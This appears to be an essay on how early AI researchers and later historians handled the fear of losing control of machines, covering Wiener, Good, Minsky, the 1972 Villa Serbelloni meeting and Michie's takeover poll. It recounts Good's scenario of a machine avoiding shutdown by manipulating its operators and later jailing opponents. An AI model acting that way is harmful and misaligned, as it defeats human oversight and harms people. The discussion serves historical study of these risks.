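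Wiener wrote that if we start a machine that acts so fast and so irrevocably that we can't learn enough to step in before it finishes, we had better be quite sure that we have given it the purpose we really desire and "not merely a colourful imitation of it". He illustrated the difference with W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a father wishes for £200 and gets it as compensation for his son's death. A machine that learned strategy from war games might similarly win on points while ruining the country it was fighting for.

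This argument doesn't need a machine that is smarter than people or has goals of its own. Bostrom describes a stock market crash that fits it, although the programs involved were not very intelligent. On 6 May 2010 a fund used a program to sell a large number of futures contracts. The program sold faster when trading was heavy, because heavy trading normally means that there are plenty of buyers. But much of the trading that afternoon came from other programs passing the same contracts back and forth, so the fund's program sold faster still, and a trillion dollars briefly vanished from the market. An automatic rule then halted trading for five seconds, and prices soon began to recover. People can therefore guard against a machine that is too fast for them, but they have to foresee the kind of trouble and build the safeguard beforehand.

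Samuel, who had been at the Dartmouth meeting, answered Wiener in *Science* that September. He argued that a machine has no will and that nothing comes out of it that somebody hasn't put in. In 1962 he wrote that AI was "neither a myth nor a threat to man". He had evidently thought about the danger and decided it wasn't real.

Samuel's own checkers program exposed a weakness in his reply to Wiener. Donald Michie, who directed research on machine intelligence at Edinburgh, pointed this out without mentioning their quarrel. In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, published in *Nature*, Michie (1973) wrote that the program had helped to discredit the cruder forms of the doctrine that "you only get out what you put in". Samuel could truthfully say that he had put in the procedure by which the program learned, but he hadn't put in the moves that beat him, which were what worried Wiener.

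### Good's argument, step by step

Good's 1965 paper, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", is mostly about how such a machine might work. His case for an intelligence explosion takes only a few sentences:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
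3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. Those machines could do the same, so there would be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

The third step is stronger than it looks. If people designed the first machine, and that machine designs better than they do, it should be able to improve on its own design.

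The fourth step is weaker, because Good doesn't show how large the improvements would be. Suppose each machine designs a successor 10 per cent better than itself. After fifty generations the machines are more than a hundred times as good as the first. But if each improvement is only half as large as the last (10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5), the machines never become more than about 21 per cent better than the first. Both series fit Good's premises, but only the first is an explosion. He also leaves out the time and materials that each new machine would need.

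Good's last step also depended on his hope that the machine would explain how to control it, but it would do so honestly only if it was already docile. People would have to solve at least part of the control problem before they could ask the machine for help with the rest.

Good had seen the danger before he wrote the paper, and long before his gloomy forecast of 1998. In a 1959 passage that lukeprog quotes, he wrote that the explosion might lead to a Utopia or to "the extermination of the human race", and that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

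In 1970 he proposed an association to study the matter, and hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980. He also explained why they shouldn't count on being able to switch the machine off. The machine could recommend its own operators and advise their employers to pay them well. It could choose older men who weren't worried about losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. It could encourage the public to laugh at its opponents as "Ludditeniks", and eventually imprison or execute them. The machine would need a good deal of power over people to take the later steps, but it could take the first if employers simply followed sensible advice. It could therefore stay switched on without a physical barrier like the mountain that protects Colossus.

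### Papert on "Superhuman Intelligence"

In January 1968, Seymour Papert, Minsky's close colleague at MIT, wrote *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, a long memo against Dreyfus. One section is titled "Superhuman Intelligence", but it is about a confusion in Dreyfus's argument, not about danger from superior machines.

Dreyfus had used the example of betting on horses. He argued that some further factor might always affect the result, such as an allergy to goldenrod or a fight between the jockey and the owner. A digital computer couldn't examine an endless list of such factors, and if it ignored some, it would sometimes do worse than an intelligent person. Papert replied that every person ignores some factors too, and will sometimes do worse than somebody else. He argued that Dreyfus had shown at most that a computer couldn't have infallible, superhuman intelligence, but to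 discredit AI research, Dreyfus needed to show that it couldn't have ordinary human intelligence.

In the preface, Papert sympathised with "humanists" who thought that technology threatened the social structure, people's image of themselves and their cultural values, and he expected "grave social and psychological problems" if anyone built robots like Asimov's. These concerns are closest to a fear of dehumanisation. He saw a "vastly greater danger" in giving up honest, informed argument because its conclusions were unwelcome. To make his point about being informed, he recalled with pleasure how he had arranged for Dreyfus to play a chess program at MIT and the program had beaten Dreyfus soundly.

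One of Papert's objections is more relevant to losing control than the section on superhuman intelligence. He complained that Dreyfus had drawn conclusions about all digital computers from the puny machines of the first decade, without asking what a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do. He also treated intelligence as a matter of degree, running from simple animals through children to adults. If there is no barrier just below human intelligence, it would be odd to find one at our level. Papert meant to defend AI against a sceptic, but his argument also supports part of Good's case for taking AI's success seriously.

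### Minsky in 1966

Minsky had already drawn that conclusion. At the end of a September 1966 *Scientific American* article, he wrote that it was unreasonable to think machines could become nearly as intelligent as people "and then stop", or to suppose that people would always be able to compete with them. He then turned to the question of control.

The passage soon reached a much larger public when Arthur C. Clarke, the science fiction writer, quoted it in *The Mind of the Machine* (Playboy, 1968). Minsky had written that the presence of superior beings would utterly change what people did and hoped for, "whether or not we could retain some sort of control of the machines ...". Clarke found the last clause ominous and said hardly any study of computers and society had faced the problem. He thought people felt safe because the computers of the day made such stupid mistakes, like threatening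 to sue a customer who owed $0.00.

Clarke quoted Good in the same article. Good had admitted that building an ultraintelligent machine would be playing with fire, but added that people had played with fire before and it had "helped keep the other animals at bay". Clarke replied that this time we might be the other animals. He also repeated Good's remark about the last invention that man need make, but left out the condition that the machine must be docile. Nilsson was more careful forty years later and included the condition.

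Minsky's words are hard to reconcile with the claim that the pioneers couldn't imagine machines beyond human level. He wrote about such machines in a magazine for the general public and mentioned that people might lose control. But he put that possibility in a subordinate clause and didn't say how likely he thought it was or how to prevent it. He seems to have found it one interesting consequence among several.

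Minsky's later popular writing sometimes came close to the fear of losing control without discussing it. *Why People Think Computers Can't* (Minsky, 1982), published in *AI Magazine*, describes a child who works on ways of learning better, then uses them to find still better ways, leading to "exponential learning growth". This is Good's intelligence explosion within one person's mind, and Minsky used it to explain human genius. He suggested that people resist the idea of a thinking machine partly because they are afraid to look too closely at their own minds. This fear of what AI might reveal is much like the one Simon described to his daughter.

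### A villa on Lake Como

In June 1972 ten men met at the Villa Serbelloni, on Lake Como in Italy, to discuss the social implications of machine intelligence. Michie organised the meeting and the Rockefeller Foundation hosted it. *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents* (Powell, 2023) reconstructs the meeting from archives in New York and London. The papers Michie chose for it included Good's on the ultraintelligent machine and one by Weizenbaum, so the group had access to both kinds of warning.

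The group's unpublished outline lists "loss of control through inability to understand complex systems", networks that might run cities with no regard for human values, aids for "political megalomaniacs", and cut-throat international competition. AI researchers themselves thus listed loss of control and misuse as separate items. They also considered whether people might merge with computers to form "mixed societies", and noted that it was controversial whether this would be good or bad.

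Michie explained the danger in *Nature* the following February. He expected that computer networks would run telephones, sewage, traffic, police and banks, and would probably learn to plan and decide for themselves. City dwellers might then depend on systems that nobody could fully understand or control. He suggested audits of computer programs, research on programs that could understand other programs, and programs to teach people how to use intelligent systems. The danger he described did not involve a superhuman machine. Nilsson briefly raised the same worry about dependence in 2009, but Michie had proposed some remedies.

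The group did very little about its list. According to Powell, the members signed a conclusion that machine intelligence needed more time to develop, and promised no further work on its social effects. Michie tried to arrange another conference in 1974, 1975 and 1976 and failed each time.

At the villa, McCarthy said it was "too early to speculate". He had thought about the subject more than this suggests. A month before the meeting, he wrote to Michie that the science fiction scenario in which people hand decisions to computers, with startling consequences, was unlikely. In May 1973 he wrote that the main danger was the successful use of AI by "the bad guys" in a conflict. In a 1974 draft he reported that many people feared uncontrollable machines, including machines that "might develop a desire to conquer the world".

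He also thought there was little anyone could or should do yet, because any method of stopping AI from getting out of hand would have to come from a better understanding of how intelligence works. This is reasonable, since it is hard to design safeguards for a machine that nobody has invented. But the same understanding would help people build the machine, and nothing in his argument ensures that they would finish the safeguards first.

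The histories have nearly forgotten the meeting. Powell found it in only one, by Margaret Boden, who wrote that McCarthy had refused to go.

### Asking the experts

The men at the villa filled in a questionnaire that included a question about the risk of an ultimate "take-over" by machines. Michie's article in *Nature* gives the results of a poll with the same question, taken among sixty-seven British and American computer scientists who worked in or close to machine intelligence. Of those who answered it, about half called the risk "negligible", most of the others called it "substantial", and a few called it "overwhelming".

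Nearly half of those who answered therefore thought the risk was more than negligible, which would be surprising if the field had never thought about danger. But they weren't necessarily frightened. Most respondents expected success in machine intelligence to enrich human intellectual and cultural life, and AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* reports that their guesses for when human-level machines would arrive were split roughly evenly between twenty years, fifty years and longer. Someone who believed in a substantial risk fifty years away could easily have kept working on AI.

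The figures are also rough, because Michie doesn't say how many of the sixty-seven people answered the question. If all of them did, about thirty thought the risk substantial or worse. If only forty did, about twenty thought so. Those who skipped the question may have thought it silly, so the true share of worried people may have been lower. And "substantial" could describe either the chance of a takeover or the harm it would do.

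In the same year, two researchers from Lockheed and two from the Stanford Research Institute published a more elaborate survey, *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973). They first listed products that progress in AI might lead to. They then ran a Delphi study, a method in which experts usually answer separately, see a summary of everybody's answers, and answer again. The experts, who all worked in AI, estimated when each product would exist as a prototype and when it would go on sale. They also judged how possible and how desirable its uses and consequences were.

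That design suits finding out what people think of a particular product, but is less suited to studying Good's fear, which is about what a machine might invent after its makers had finished with it.

The two surveys may not be independent evidence that experts were worried about a takeover. AI Impacts points out that the paper by Firschein and colleagues includes a table that appears to come from Michie's poll. A historian who used that table to confirm the poll would be counting the same people twice.

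### How much of Bostrom's claim survives

The claim about lip service is wrong, because the group at the Villa Serbelloni gave a good deal of it, and two of AI's four "fathers", Minsky and McCarthy, had written about the question of control by 1973. The claim that the pioneers failed to imagine superhuman machines is wrong about Minsky and badly wrong about Good.

Bostrom has a stronger case that most of the pioneers didn't think seriously about the danger. Good's association didn't exist by 1980, Michie couldn't get his colleagues to a second conference, and McCarthy's reason for waiting was also a reason not to start work on the problem. Wiener and Good did think hard about it, but Wiener had never joined the AI researchers and Good was a statistician. It would be more accurate to say that many pioneers knew about the danger but hardly any worked on it.

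### Minsky, *Life* and the pets

On 20 November 1970, *Life* magazine published an article by Brad Darrach that called the robot Shakey "the first electronic person". The real robot operated in a few specially prepared rooms at the Stanford Research Institute. Michie describes a typical problem in which Shakey had to get a box into a particular room by pushing things around, without ever leaving a wedge in the same room as a box.

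Darrach was more interested in what would come next. He quoted Minsky as saying that in three to eight years there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being. It would educate itself, reach genius level within months, and soon afterwards have incalculable powers. Other researchers told Darrach that this was too optimistic and suggested fifteen years instead. He also quoted Minsky as saying that once computers got control, "we might never get it back", and that people would survive only as long as the machines allowed, perhaps as pets if they were lucky.

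McCorduck and Crevier both report Minsky's protest that the magazine had misquoted him, and both connect it with the timetable. McCorduck calls the article "scurrilous publicity." Nilsson had even more reason to remember it, because he worked on Shakey, but he doesn't quote Minsky when he discusses machines taking over.

The disputed quotations can be checked against what Minsky himself had published. In 1967 he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation". That prediction is bold, but a generation is much longer than three to eight years, so his complaint about the timetable is believable.

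The remark about control, however, fits what Minsky had written in 1966, that machines wouldn't stop at our level and that people might not be able to keep control of them. Darrach may have sharpened the wording or made up the sentence, but Minsky had already expressed the idea.

The joke about pets doesn't appear in the 1966 passage. Darrach's 1970 article in *Life* attributes it to Minsky, and McCorduck's 2019 memoir attributes it to Fredkin, who was also at MIT. Both attributions could be right, since either man could have heard the joke from the other, Fredkin could have read it in *Life*, or it could have been going round the laboratory for years. The evidence for Minsky is earlier, though McCorduck liked Fredkin better than Darrach liked Minsky. Neither source shows who said it first. McCorduck's interview transcripts might show whether either man used the image with her, and Darrach's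 notes, if anyone kept them, might show what Minsky said to him.

The quarrel over Darrach's article probably affected how people remembered the fear. The article combined an exaggerated account of a robot and a doubtful timetable with a warning that came partly from Minsky. Once the researchers had rejected the article, they had no need to answer the warning separately. Someone who knows the episode only from McCorduck's summary will think that a journalist frightened the public about a harmless robot, but the article attributes its most frightening lines to Minsky, one of AI's founders.

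The table compares the documents with how the histories use them. For McCorduck, it relies mainly on her own chapter summaries, and for Nilsson, on his discussions of machines taking over. Crevier appears where he is known to have used or omitted a document.

| Document | What it contains about losing control | What the histories do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Wiener's paper, 1960 | A fast machine may carry out the wrong purpose before anyone can stop it | Nilsson omits it |
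| Good's paper, 1965 | An explosion of intelligence, with docility as a condition | Nilsson quotes it with the condition; McCorduck's summaries omit Good |
| Minsky's article, 1966 | People might not keep control | Nilsson omits it |
| Papert's memo, 1968 | Nothing in the section on superhuman intelligence | McCorduck mentions the chess game that he arranged |
| *Life* on Shakey, 1970 | Minsky, as quoted, on lost control and pets | McCorduck attacks it; Crevier reports Minsky's protest; Nilsson omits the quotation |
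| Serbelloni outline, 1972 | Loss of control, in a list of risks | All three omit it |
| Michie's poll, 1973 | Nearly half of those answering see more than a negligible risk of takeover | McCorduck's summaries and Nilsson omit it |
| Survey by Firschein and colleagues, 1973 | A table that appears to repeat Michie's poll | McCorduck's summaries and Nilsson omit it |

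## Historians' explanations of the pattern

*An introduction to the history of AI*, which opens a 2023 journal issue on the subject, says that professional historians have only recently given AI sustained attention. Most of them did not set out to study the fear of losing control, but their findings help explain why the insiders treated it as they did.

### What McCorduck's transcripts contain

Philip Mirowski, an economist at the University of Notre Dame who also writes about the history of science, reviewed *Machines Who Think* for *AI Magazine* in 2003. McCorduck quoted praise from the review on her web page, but most of the review is critical. She had written that AI "did not originate in the search for solutions to practical problems" and traced it to an ancient dream. Mirowski thought it came largely from practical problems, and he found support in McCorduck's own interviews.

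The problems belonged to *operations research*, the use of mathematics to help armies and companies make decisions. By the mid-1950s its experts had done well with clearly defined problems, but they risked being ranked with accountants, far below executives and generals. In Mirowski's account, Newell and Simon wanted to tackle the vaguer problems that executives and generals settled by judgment, and a program that could reason offered a way to do it.

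J. C. Shaw, who wrote the Logic Theorist with them, told McCorduck much the same thing on 16 June 1975. He said he had seen AI "not as the threat continually written about in science fiction" but as a way to overcome the limits of operations research. According to Mirowski, she didn't follow up on such comments in the interviews, and the book barely mentions operations research.

Mirowski quotes Shaw to show where AI came from, but the remark also shows a participant treating the danger as fiction four years before McCorduck's book came out, so the chroniclers didn't invent that habit. But the remark is only one sentence, Shaw made it twenty years after the work it describes, and Mirowski doesn't give the question that prompted it.

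In another transcript, from October 1974, Minsky joked that Newell and Simon "have always pretended" to care how humans work, while his own group had pretended not to care very much. Mirowski thinks Newell and Simon deliberately stayed vague about whether their machines would replace people or assist them, because vagueness helped a new discipline find supporters. It also made the question of control easy to avoid, since a general stays in command if a program advises him but not if it replaces him.

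Mirowski had his own preferred account of AI's origins. He had published a book on economics and computing the year before, and he traced AI's roots to a field he had already studied. The two origins are also compatible, since a researcher can want to build a mind and tell the Air Force that it will help with logistics.

### Soldiers, managers and a brand name

Other historians share his complaint. *Histories of Artificial Intelligence*, a University of Cambridge rationale for a research seminar, calls books like Nilsson's "rich but narrow participant accounts". It says critics have faulted these books, and McCorduck's and Crevier's surveys, for neglecting AI's military, economic and political setting. It cites the historian Jonnie Penn, who found that the US Air Force paid for the Logic Theorist and that the program imitated decision-making in a company, not in a brain.

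Thomas Haigh, a historian at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, gives the military money less weight. In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, an article for the computer science magazine *Communications of the ACM*, he points out that military agencies supplied about 80 per cent of all federal research money in the 1950s, so AI's military funding was not unusual. He regards the field's founders as "brilliant boondogglers" who diverted a small share of Cold War spending to their own obsessions.

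Whichever view is right, military funding bears more directly on misuse than on loss of control, so Haigh's idea of AI as a brand is more useful here. In *Conjoined Twins*, another article in the series, he describes how researchers at a few elite institutions used the name to tie their work to lofty goals and win support. On his web page *AI History Project*, he adds that they have promised imminent revolution since the 1950s, although the technology behind the promise has changed abruptly several times. Warnings about superhuman machines also assume that machines will soon be very capable, so anyone who had seen that promise fail for thirty years had some reason to discount the warnings too.

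Haigh also shows that the field's collective memory came from only a few people. The "first AI winter" of the 1970s was hardest on laboratories that depended on the American defence research agency, and members of those laboratories were the most likely to give keynote speeches and write memoirs. Yet membership of the main American society for AI specialists rose from 1,241 in 1973 to about 3,500 in mid-1978. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the 1977 international conference, whereas McCorduck had interviewed thirty-six. We know almost nothing about what people other than the leaders thought about danger, and only a little about what the leaders said.

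### Myths that researchers helped to make

In *Imagining the thinking machine*, Natale and Ballatore (2017) tested an earlier scholar's claim that the press created the idea of the thinking machine through exaggeration, which computer scientists tried to correct. That account would suit the insiders. Natale and Ballatore searched two magazines for technically minded readers, *Scientific American* and *New Scientist*, from the 1950s to the early 1970s. From roughly 1,800 articles, they chose about 100 in each magazine to read closely.

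They use "myth" for a story that guides what people do, whether or not it is true. In their sample, leading AI researchers themselves spread the myth of a thinking machine. Writers described computers with words used for brains, children and animals, and treated present failures as future achievements. A 1971 headline announced that a Japanese robot had "real feeling", although the article was about its sense of touch. The researchers' complaints about *Life* and other sensational coverage are therefore only partly fair.

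Natale and Ballatore also argue that critics helped to sustain the myth, because disputes attract attention. They compare AI with research on the paranormal, where believers and sceptics both depend on the argument continuing. The attention that disputes attract may help to explain why McCorduck gave Dreyfus a whole chapter, since the quarrel over whether machines can think, which included a chess match, makes a good story. Ballatore and Natale's *Technological failures, controversies and the myth of AI* (2023) extends the account of the myth to the field's repeated failures and revivals.

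But the disputes they describe are mostly about whether a machine could equal the human mind, with some concern about unemployment. Minsky's 1966 remark about losing control, which appeared in one of their two magazines, doesn't fit those disputes because Minsky believed a machine could equal the human mind.

In *The automaton chronicles*, Cave and Dihal (2018) trace intelligent machines from Homer to the television series *Westworld* and call rebellion the most potent of the fears about them. They argue that we want beings "superhuman in capacity, but subhuman in status". In their account, we want machines that can do everything we can and more, so we imagine them with minds of their own, and then we fear those minds.

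This explanation improves on McCorduck's two attitudes because it doesn't need separate origins for the hope and the fear. Hephaestus, who made the helpful golden attendants, is also said to have made Talos, a bronze giant that threw boulders at ships approaching Crete. The explanation also comes closer to an argument about real machines, since a servant capable of running a household unsupervised could also disobey. But Cave and Dihal are explaining stories, and they don't try to show that a capable machine would want to disobey.

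Lindquist (2026) argues in *Weird A.I* that the mid-century designers of neural networks wanted their machines to seem strange and made room for intuition and emotion, whereas standard histories present computing as a project of calculation and control. If he is right, the unease that McCorduck attributed to an old religious taboo was partly a response to an effect the designers intended.

### Four explanations and five books

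Historians suggest four reasons why these histories treat the fear of losing control as they do. The participants and chroniclers who wrote them may have been protecting their friends, or defending a field under attack. They may have been following the habits of popular science books, which often open with myth and close with the future. Or the machines may have been too weak to worry about.

Differences among the five books in the table help to separate these reasons. The entries on the slump follow Haigh, who says in Communications of the ACM that the real AI winter began when the expert-system bubble burst and lasted two decades.

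| Book | Author's tie to the researchers | State of the field | Intended readers | What happens to the fear of losing control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Machines Who Think*, 1979 | Friend | Critics attacking it, money short in Britain | General | McCorduck explains it through myth and religion |
| *The Fifth Generation*, 1983 | A researcher and a friend | Boom | General | The danger is Japan |
| Crevier's *AI*, 1993 | Trained in the field | Early in the slump | General | It is one of three closing futures |
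| Nilsson's *Quest*, 2010 | Researcher | End of the slump | Technical | Short passages, one of them calling the concerns valid |
| *This Could Be Important*, 2019 | Friend | Boom, with public alarm | General | McCorduck blames male privilege but thinks subjugation possible |

### Friendship

Friendship with the researchers was probably not the main reason, since it should have led the authors closest to them to play down the danger most and leave out whatever embarrassed their friends. Nilsson was as close to the researchers as anyone, and he called Omohundro's concerns valid. McCorduck had been a friend of the founders for some forty years when she wrote in 2004 that the dangerous scenarios were "entirely plausible".

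Shaw's remark fits this explanation poorly. A friend protecting AI's reputation should have been glad to print a pioneer's statement that he had never seen AI as a threat, but McCorduck left it out. She also ignored Simon's often-stated view that AI's history went back almost to the beginnings of operations research, and kept to her own account even though he was one of her closest friends.

On other matters, Mirowski finds Simon's opinions throughout the book, such as in its disdain for philosophers and its choice of Dartmouth as the turning point. McCorduck also treats von Neumann's later doubts as a kind of perversity, although according to Mirowski, von Neumann objected only to trying to copy the human mind. Friendship probably affected whose judgment McCorduck trusted, especially about critics, more than how much danger she was willing to mention.

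### A field under attack

Authors who were defending AI would be expected to say least about its dangers when its funding was in doubt. Powell has the best evidence for this, from the planning of the 1972 meeting at the Villa Serbelloni. In April 1971 Michie proposed a discussion of "the social responsibility of the machine intelligence researcher", which was to be about threats, including unemployment, military dangers and damage to people's image of their own minds. Then Lighthill began the inquiry that led to Michie's laboratory losing much of its support. By the time the group met, the title referred to "social implications", and the group's report gave roughly equal space to benefits and risks. Powell suggests that the threat to Michie's funding may have caused the change.

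The comparison is useful because the organiser and the subject stayed the same. But Michie didn't list machines taking over among the threats in 1971, whereas he did include it in the questionnaire he handed out at the villa. The attack may have made the programme more cheerful, but the fear of losing control was still on it.

The books fit the explanation badly. *The Fifth Generation* came out during a boom and hardly mentions the danger, while Crevier described machines taking over the planet when the field was in a slump. It is also unclear how someone defending AI would have treated the danger. Lighthill, Taube and Dreyfus said AI was not delivering or could not work. In reply to them, a warning that machines might become too powerful would almost have advertised the field, and Haigh says the field's health depended on persuading sponsors that spectacular success was close.

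A narrower explanation works better. In the 1970s the people who could hurt the field were sceptics, so its defenders wrote mainly about them, as Papert did in his memo and McCorduck did in her chapters on the critics. They would have had little reason to discuss Good, who did not threaten anyone's funding.

The habit of treating criticism as an attack continued after the threat to funding had passed. Skinner (2012), in *Building the Second Mind*, a history of AI in the 1960s and 1970s, recalls that after the Second World War many people thought the idea of thinking machines sinister. She titles her chapters on later opposition "The AI Culture Wars" and blames a "pernicious anti-technological philosophy". She calls a general belief in scientific progress an occupational requirement for writing such a book. No laboratory was at risk of closing because of her history, so a liking for technology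 can produce the same tone even when funding is not under threat.

The picture of AI researchers under attack from outside critics also affects current debate. In August 2026, the Harvard professor Jill Lepore asked in a newspaper essay why nobody had listened to warnings about AI. In a letter excerpted in AInauten's *Why the threat from the rampaging AI machine went ignored*, Michie's son Jonathan replied that AI researchers and others had met in Italy in 1972 to discuss the dangers. He was defending his father, but the archives support his main point.

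### Myth first, future last

The conventions of popular science may determine where a fear appears, whatever the author thinks of it. Nilsson's book fits this explanation very well, since 4 of the 4.5 pages that bear on the subject are in the first and last of its thirty-five chapters. Crevier also leaves the danger until the end. Even Cave and Dihal, who are scholars of these stories, open with a legend about Descartes and a clockwork copy of his dead daughter.

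But Nilsson was writing a technical history, and the habit also appears in a short draft by John McCarthy. *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987) begins the prehistory of thinking machines with religion and the gods who made man. McCarthy wasn't writing for general readers, so the opening may reflect how people in the field thought about its ancestry, and not only a way to make books appealing. By then, they could also have learned it from McCorduck.

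Histories of AI have a better reason than convention to end with the future. Donahue (2021), in *Android Linguistics*, points out that AI was unusual among sciences because nobody had ever observed its main object, an intelligent machine. Researchers had ordinary software and a vision of what it would become, and they needed an argument to connect the two. On Donahue's account, unlike a history of chemistry, a history of AI that stopped at the present would have left out its subject. The fear of losing control was about the same unobserved machine, so it also had to come in the last chapter.

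This explains where the fear appears in these histories but not how writers respond to it, since two writers can follow the same plan and disagree completely in the final chapter. The plan has also begun to change. Li's memoir opens with public worry about AI, and Schmidhuber's history discusses the future but doesn't mention golems.

### Weak machines

If the weakness of the machines explains the pattern, authors should have written more about losing control as computers improved, and early authors should have answered the fear with "not yet". Much of the evidence fits this explanation. McCorduck's friends and the younger Hinton both thought success was a long way off, and the subject became hard to avoid in memoirs only after neural networks began to succeed.

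The strength of AI systems seems to affect how many people ask whether humans could lose control of them more than it affects how any particular expert answers. Good, Wiener and Minsky had all raised the danger by 1966, when computers could do very little. Crevier took it seriously during a slump in the field, and LeCun dismissed it in 2019, after a program had beaten the best Go players.

An author's expectations also matter more than what machines could do at the time. In 1960 Simon wrote that in much less than twenty-five years machines would be technically able to take over "any and all human functions in organizations". He expected relatively fewer scientists and executives, and more "mahouts and wheelbarrow pushers" (a mahout drives an elephant). Someone who believed this couldn't dismiss the danger as too remote to discuss. If machines could do every executive's job, people would stay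 in charge only as long as they insisted on it, but Simon presented the change as a matter of who would do which work. His calm must have had another source, perhaps the belief, which he later expressed to his daughter, that the fear came from wounded pride.

### What only insiders could record

Critics of insider history depend on it for evidence. Mirowski could quote Shaw and Minsky against McCorduck because she had interviewed them in the 1970s and given away the transcripts. In an essay for Solar Protocol, the historian Stephanie Dick argues that standard accounts exaggerate the importance of the Dartmouth meeting, and her evidence is McCarthy's complaint to McCorduck that everyone there was "pretty stubborn" about their own ideas. An outsider with no friends in the field might have written a more critical book, but would probably have had fewer such remarks to include.

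McCarthy acknowledged the limits of his memory in the 1987 draft, writing that he had not interviewed anyone or looked at documents, and that "a historian is required for that". Some insiders also pay more attention to funding than the critics suggest. Haigh notes that scientists who write history usually leave funding to professional historians, but that Nilsson and other AI insiders built their histories around it. More recently, *History of Ideas in the Science of AI* (2026), by the AI researcher Luc Steels with Ann Dooms and Remi van Trijp, set out to replace the familiar series of breakthroughs with an account of intertwined ideas that merge and sometimes fade.

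Technical knowledge matters when writing about the fear of losing control. Nilsson could recognise that Omohundro's argument was serious when it was two years old and had little to do with mainstream AI. A historian looking for the Pentagon's influence might well have passed over it.

The academic historians haven't given the fear of losing control much more room than the insiders did. The themes of the 2023 journal issue are hidden labour, the shaping of people's behaviour, disingenuous rhetoric and injustice in what counts as knowledge. Its editors use "control" to mean the control that states and companies exercise over people. Powell, who recovered the best evidence that researchers discussed a takeover, criticises those researchers for concentrating on machines with human-level intelligence, and compares them with researchers today who neglect more immediate harms. Those harms are real,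 and the insiders often ignored them. But putting them first is a judgment about which danger deserves attention, and it can lead a historian to pass over the fear of losing control as easily as friendship or loyalty could.
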